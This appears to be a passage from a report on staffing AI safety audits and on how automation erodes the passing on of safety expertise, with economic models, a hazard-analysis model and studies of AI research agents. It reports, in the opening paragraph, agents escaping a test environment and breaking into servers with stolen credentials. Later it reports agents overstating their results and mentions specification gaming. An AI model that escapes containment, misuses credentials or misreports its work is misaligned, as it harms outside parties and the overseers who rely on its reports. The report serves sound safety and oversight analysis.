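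An outside evaluator can pass on lessons in more detail than a summary does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Other developers could read about the failure without first experiencing it themselves. But the investigators needed people inside OpenAI to explain what the records meant, and Korbak says he was fired over this work.

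### Who can audit the AI companies

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to form internal teams to monitor the safety of their models and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The accord is nonbinding, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it sets no penalty for missing the date.

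According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. They are therefore due to hire their auditors before the minimum standards exist. Without the detailed rules and century of precedent that financial auditors can start from, the first AI safety auditors will have to decide for themselves which controls matter and what would count as evidence that they work, so the companies are hiring them for their judgement about safety assurance.

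The number of people needed may not be large. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly 78 working days. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six companies releases three major models a year and needs a review of that size for four dangers in each. The reviews would take about 5,600 days a year, which 26 full-time reviewers could cover. Auditors would also have to run tests, interview staff and inspect security, so the real number might be several times higher. Even so, the field could probably fill the posts, though it would have more trouble finding people who have seen a safeguard fail and know where to look first.

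| Possible auditors | Where they gained their experience | What they would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators such as METR | Testing companies' models, and in some cases working at those companies | Experience of auditing management and security as well as models |
| Accounting and consulting firms | Checking accounts and computer security | Judgement about when a model's test result is misleading |
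| Safety engineers | Aviation, rail or nuclear power | Practice with systems that learn their behaviour from data |
| Former AI company staff | Building or testing advanced models | Distance from former colleagues and employers |

No row of the table contains everything an audit needs, so a mixed team seems best. Its members would need time to learn to work together, and the companies have allowed themselves less than four weeks between the announcement and the deadline. They could meet the deadline by signing a contract and naming a few auditors, who could then spend the first months learning from the company they are supposed to check. That would be a sensible start, as long as nobody presents the first report as the work of an experienced team.

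Many of the best-qualified candidates for auditing AI companies will have trained at those companies, or under people who did. Christiano, Leike and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote an influential paper together in 2017 on training AI from human preferences. Christiano later joined a government testing body, while Leike and Amodei ended up at Anthropic, whose models such bodies test. Shared training helps people understand one another quickly, but it may also leave them with the same blind spots. The FAA saw both effects with designees employed by manufacturers.

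Financial auditing has rules that give some protection against the more ordinary conflicts of interest. After Enron collapsed, having paid its auditor large consulting fees, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also made firms wait a year before auditing a company that had hired a member of the audit team into a senior finance post. AI safety could easily copy the first rule. Waiting periods would have bigger drawbacks, because so few people have the experience and their knowledge of current models goes out of date so quickly. A company could instead disclose where each auditor used to work and include at least one senior reviewer from another industry.

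The terms of access may matter more than the choice of firm. Auditors need to talk to engineers without a manager or lawyer present, and those engineers need to know in advance that they won't lose their jobs for answering honestly. Congress had to write a similar protection into law for Boeing's representatives after the 737 MAX crashes. The contracts also have to specify what knowledge auditors may take from one company to the next. If each contract makes everything an auditor learns confidential, six teams could find the same faulty safeguard at six companies, and none would be free to warn the others.

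## What happens to safety expertise when AI does the routine work

The auditors AI companies are now hiring will need assurance judgement, which people usually develop while doing simpler jobs beside someone who already has it. A junior engineer fills in a hazard log, reads test transcripts or repeats a calculation, and asks questions while doing so. AI now does much of this work. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), people in AI research increasingly use AI to write and check code and to write tests. This saves experts time, but it could leave the next generation with fewer chances to learn from them. AI can also help organisations record what their experts know, and it may be starting to acquire some of their judgement.

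### Junior work as payment for training

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents an economic model of this problem. One motivating case is robotic surgery, where a senior surgeon can operate with little help from trainees. A chief of surgery told the researcher Matt Beane that new surgeons had watched operations without performing them, and that watching was not enough to make someone a surgeon.

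In the model, everyone starts as a novice and later becomes an expert. Novices pick up tacit knowledge by doing routine tasks for experts. They have no savings to pay for lessons and can't use unwritten knowledge as security for a loan, so they pay by working for low wages. The better the mentor, the lower the wage a novice will accept. But wages can't fall below zero, so the best mentors have more applicants than places.

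AI safety fellows receive a stipend, but their mentors are often unpaid, and part of what mentors get in return is help with experiments. A mentor who is short of time has less reason to take a fellow if an AI agent can run the same experiments overnight.

A 2026 revision of the paper examines what happens when machines can do more of the routine tasks. Each expert then needs fewer novices. Every novice still finds a mentor, but some who would have worked for the best experts work for weaker ones, so they learn less and later have less to teach. The best mentors have too little reason to prevent this, because even when a novice works for free, the mentor gets back less than the teaching is worth.

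In the revised paper's numerical example, each expert trains 1.2 novices instead of 1.7, and machines are twice as productive as novices. After *t* generations, output is 1.68 × 0.84^*t* times what it would have been without the new machines. (The 0.84 is the square root of 1.2 ÷ 1.7, and the square root reflects the assumed spread of skill among experts.) Output is 68% higher at first, 41% higher after one generation, 19% higher after two, about the same after three and 16% lower after four. Whether the machines make people better off overall depends on how much weight people give to later generations.

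The 2025 version applied a slightly different model, in which novices learn less because they work with fewer experts, to the American economy. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks would reduce annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would reduce it by about 0.35. In the second case, output would be 7 to 12% higher within ten years but 16 to 20% lower after a century. These figures are rough illustrations that assume about two-thirds of growth comes from the spread of tacit knowledge and leave out any new junior jobs or inventions that AI might bring.

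Hiring data are consistent with the first step of the argument. Ide cites research in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. A Danish study found little effect on earnings. The revised model depends on who now trains the juniors who would have had those jobs, which neither result shows.

### When automation helps apprentices

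The model also gives conditions under which automation does no harm to learning, or even improves it:

- Experts use the time they save to run more projects, and take on more novices in total. This works only if machines need much less supervision than novices do. It fails if the remaining novice tasks still take up most of the expert's attention.
- New technology creates new junior tasks. AI testers, for example, now have to check the work of AI reviewers.
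- The automated tasks taught novices nothing.
- Each expert teaches better with fewer novices to look after.

The third condition is probably the most useful for a safety team, because managers can act on it task by task. Reading failed test transcripts teaches a good deal, while copying hazards into a standard template teaches very little, though both look like drudgery. Software that answered factories' questions about damaged weapon parts, for example, would have saved Livermore's designers a lot of time but ended much of their contact with the factories. Before automating a task, a manager could write down the questions juniors ask while doing it. If they never ask any, the team is unlikely to lose much by automating it.

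### How an AI draft can narrow a hazard analysis

Experienced engineers may also do worse when AI does the first part of their work. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, divides competence in safety engineering into five dimensions:

- Domain knowledge covers how the system works and how a failure spreads through it.
- Standards expertise covers the rules that apply and how to get approval.
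- Operational experience comes from seeing how systems fail in use.
- Contextual understanding means recognising that the same fault is worse in some places than others. A sudden arm movement by a robot is a small problem in a supervised factory and a critical one in the home of somebody with dementia.
- Judgement comes from making predictions about risk and finding out whether they were right.

On this account, current AI is good at standards and paperwork but weaker in the last three dimensions. The "shadow" is the set of hazards that an engineer fails to consider because of what the AI wrote. Siddique describes four mechanisms that produce it and, for each, assumes a value for how much of the engineer's ability to find new hazards remains.

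| Mechanism | Effect on an engineer who reviews an AI draft | Ability that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Kinds of hazard that don't fit the draft's categories become harder to think of | 80% |
| Attention allocation | Checking the draft takes most of the time, which leaves little for a fresh search | 30% |
| Confidence asymmetry | The engineer drops some good findings because the AI didn't have them | 70% |
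| Time compression | Managers see how quickly the draft appeared and shorten the schedule | 60% |

Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which an engineer working alone would find 85 and an AI's draft lists 65. If the draft didn't influence the engineer, they would find about 30 of the 35 hazards it missed, and the final list would contain about 95. With all four mechanisms at work, the engineer finds about 10% as many of the missed hazards (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6), or 3 of the 35. The final list then contains 68 hazards, 17 fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

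The percentages multiply because each mechanism acts on what the others have left. To add a hazard to the list, the engineer has to think of it, have time to look into it, and trust the finding enough to keep it. Multiplying the losses gives a smaller total than adding them, not a far larger one as the paper says. The losses of 20%, 70%, 30% and 40% add up to 160%, which is more than the engineer had to lose. By the paper's formula, the AI would also have to find 84 of the 100 hazards for the draft to do no harm, not 74 as the paper says, so on these assumptions it would have to be almost as good as the engineer.

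The comparison between 85 and 68 is also uneven, because the engineer working alone gets the full schedule and the engineer with the draft gets 60% of it. With equal schedules, Siddique's formulas give these results.

| Way of working | Hazards found, full schedule | Hazards found, 40% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85 | 51 |
| AI writes a draft, engineer reviews it | 70 | 68 |
| Engineer works first, AI then looks for gaps | 90 | 67 |

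With enough time, letting the engineer go first is much better. With the shorter schedule, the order hardly matters, and both ways of using AI beat working alone. The formulas probably exaggerate the harm from lost time, since they cut the number of hazards found by 40% when time falls by 40%, and engineers tend to find the obvious ones early. But the middle row suggests a practical danger, because a team that starts from AI drafts finds only two fewer hazards when managers cut the schedule, which makes the cut look almost harmless.

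The paper also recommends having people and AI list hazards separately and then merging the lists. Its estimate of 88 hazards for the merged list assumes three engineers. With one engineer, the same formula gives 84, slightly fewer than the engineer finds alone.

All these results follow from formulas and assumed values. Siddique chose values that seemed plausible given research on automation, and calls for experiments to measure them. Such an experiment could measure the mechanisms' combined effect instead of estimating each one separately. If the AI finds 65 hazards, its draft is an improvement as long as the engineer keeps more than about two-thirds of their usual ability to find the rest.

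### What experiments with professionals have found

Some evidence supports the general worry. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 management consultants, in which those using AI did 19 percentage points worse on a task beyond the AI's abilities. In another study, researchers asked four language models to carry out a standard hazard analysis for process plants, and only 19 to 37% of the scenarios they produced made sense. Those models are old, and current ones should do better. A better AI draft would miss fewer hazards, but it might also make the engineer less inclined to look for the ones it missed.

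To measure lost skill, researchers have to see how people perform without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues did this in a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland, whose clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The fall appeared within months, despite the doctors' years of experience. However, the study compared different patients at different times, so something besides the AI may have changed.

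Customer support staff seem to have gained skill instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied an AI assistant that suggested replies, and Ide reports that it raised productivity by 15% on average and by 30% among less experienced staff. The original study also found that staff who had used the assistant for a while still worked faster when it was unavailable, a sign that they had learned from it.

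The difference may come from what people did while using the software. Support staff read good replies and decided whether to use them, so they saw many examples of skilled work. The colonoscopy software did the searching, which was the skill the doctors needed to practise. Developers could likewise build a hazard-analysis tool that lists the hazards, or one that prompts the engineer to say what would happen if a particular sensor failed before showing its own answer.

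Automation reduces the number of apprenticeships that experts offer. Ide (2025) warns that helpful assistants may also reduce the number that novices want. If novices can get an expert's answer from software, they have less reason to accept low pay and long hours to learn to find it themselves.

### Turning unwritten practice into instructions

AI agents also give organisations a new reason to write down what their staff know. An agent that joins a software project makes the same mistakes as a newcomer because it hasn't been given the local rules. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes how Yahoo turned many of these rules into 87 "skills", packages of instructions that agents use for particular kinds of task. Each skill lists the aim, the steps, the tools to use, the actions the agent may not take, and the skills that might come next. It also includes a small program that checks the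 result against the company's standards.

In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. Bakal works at Yahoo, and the survey recorded engineers' impressions, so it doesn't show whether agents or new staff made fewer mistakes. The research Bakal reviews on simpler instruction files has mixed results. One study found that the files cut agents' running time by 28%, while another found that they lowered the success rate and raised costs by more than 20%. Only 14.5% of 2,303 such files contained rules about security or governance, which is a poor sign for safety uses.

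The biggest attraction for safety teams is that software can load the right instructions every time, whereas NASA's managers had to remember to open their database of lessons. An AI testing team could write a skill that makes an agent check whether the harness preserves the model's private reasoning before reporting a low score, so the team would benefit from the lesson even if nobody remembered it.

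Skills mostly capture relational knowledge, which somebody could have written down already. They could not have preserved the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, because its makers didn't know that the impurity mattered. Skills may also leave out the reasons behind a rule. Models can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, so Bakal recommends compressing the knowledge to little more than the agent needs to act. A team should therefore keep the longer version too, and link the two.

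Someone still has to record what experts know but haven't written down. Los Alamos has video interviews with retiring staff and an AI search tool for its archive, and a language model could do both the interviewing and the searching. It could read a whole project file, find decisions that the file doesn't explain, and ask the engineers about them while they still remember. Human interviewers rarely have time to prepare this thoroughly. But an AI interviewer would not see an inspector hesitate over a scorch mark, and engineers might be less frank about their managers if they knew the company would store every answer. Other engineers could test how much the interviews captured by using them to repeat an analysis.

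### Does AI have research judgement?

Losing apprentices would matter less if AI itself had good judgement. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI research, which also requires people to decide what to test and when the evidence is good enough.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra funds for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the 11 researchers who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

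One question was how to detect when a model is working on data unlike its training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal would help. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". It is the same mistake as deciding that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it failed one set of tests. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

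The agents could have another copy of the AI review their drafts, and over about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It also pointed out that six failed signals did not rule out a seventh. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important, when a large part of assurance judgement is picking out the doubt that matters most. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

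*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) covers only two papers, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on how fast AI will progress, which could have influenced the work. The researchers also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got locked into their early conclusions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model probably doesn't fully explain them.

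*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that had a numerical target, so the results depended less on a reviewer's taste. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that method, developed by human researchers, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated these results.

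AI doesn't always exaggerate. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that their agents had misrepresented results, and the agents repeatedly dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But a safety team can't tell from a confident summary whether it is exaggerated. Someone with enough experience to notice what is missing has to read the underlying results.

Models are getting better at this kind of work. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Two earlier models gained most of their speed by shortening the training schedule, whereas Claude Fable introduced new ideas. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on tasks that Epoch's staff do, including planning research projects.

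The failures in these studies may therefore not last long. Even so, a company that stops training people now because it expects AI to acquire their judgement would take a considerable risk. If it were wrong, it would need years to train replacements, and by then some of the people who could have taught them would have left. Training a few juniors it turned out not to need would be a much smaller loss.

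### Collins on what machines can learn

Collins thought machines could take over somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance a bicycle, because engineers can imitate the physical mechanisms it depends on. He expected them to remain unable to acquire collective tacit knowledge, because they don't take part in the life of a group. In his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*, he argued that no computer would become fluent in a human language unless it was fully embedded in human society.

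Collins's prediction that machines could not become fluent without living in society looks wrong, because current models are fluent and don't live in society in any ordinary sense. Collins could reply that their fluency comes from the many millions of people whose writing they learned from, and that feedback from users embeds them in society a little. That reasonably describes how the models work, but it gives up much of the original claim. If a machine can learn how a group talks from a large enough record of its conversations, taking part may not be necessary.

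A laser builder's unwritten skill could reach another laboratory only through visits and phone calls. Developers can't fully put a trained model's abilities into words either, but they can copy the model to another computer in minutes. Ide calls this a hybrid, as easy to spread as written knowledge and as hard to inspect as an expert's intuition. An organisation that relied on such a model would keep the ability when its staff retired, but it might have nobody who could tell when the ability no longer suited the circumstances.

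Collins's point about staying in touch with a group has held up better. Reviewers' idea of a publishable paper shifts from year to year, and a model whose training ended last winter is like an expert who left the group then. The agents' poor sense of that standard is only weak evidence for his account, because the AI reviewer recognised that the papers fell short, and many human beginners misjudge the standard too.

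A better test could come from the method Collins and Evans developed for interactional expertise, in which experts question a practitioner and a pretender without knowing which is which. Members of a safety team could question a colleague and an AI model in this way about cases the team argued over last month, then repeat the exercise after the model had spent six months reading the team's messages. If they could still tell which was the model, Collins's view would gain support. If they couldn't, they would know that the model could talk like a member of the team. They would still have to find out whether it identifies the right hazards, by recording its predictions before each safety test and comparing them with the results.
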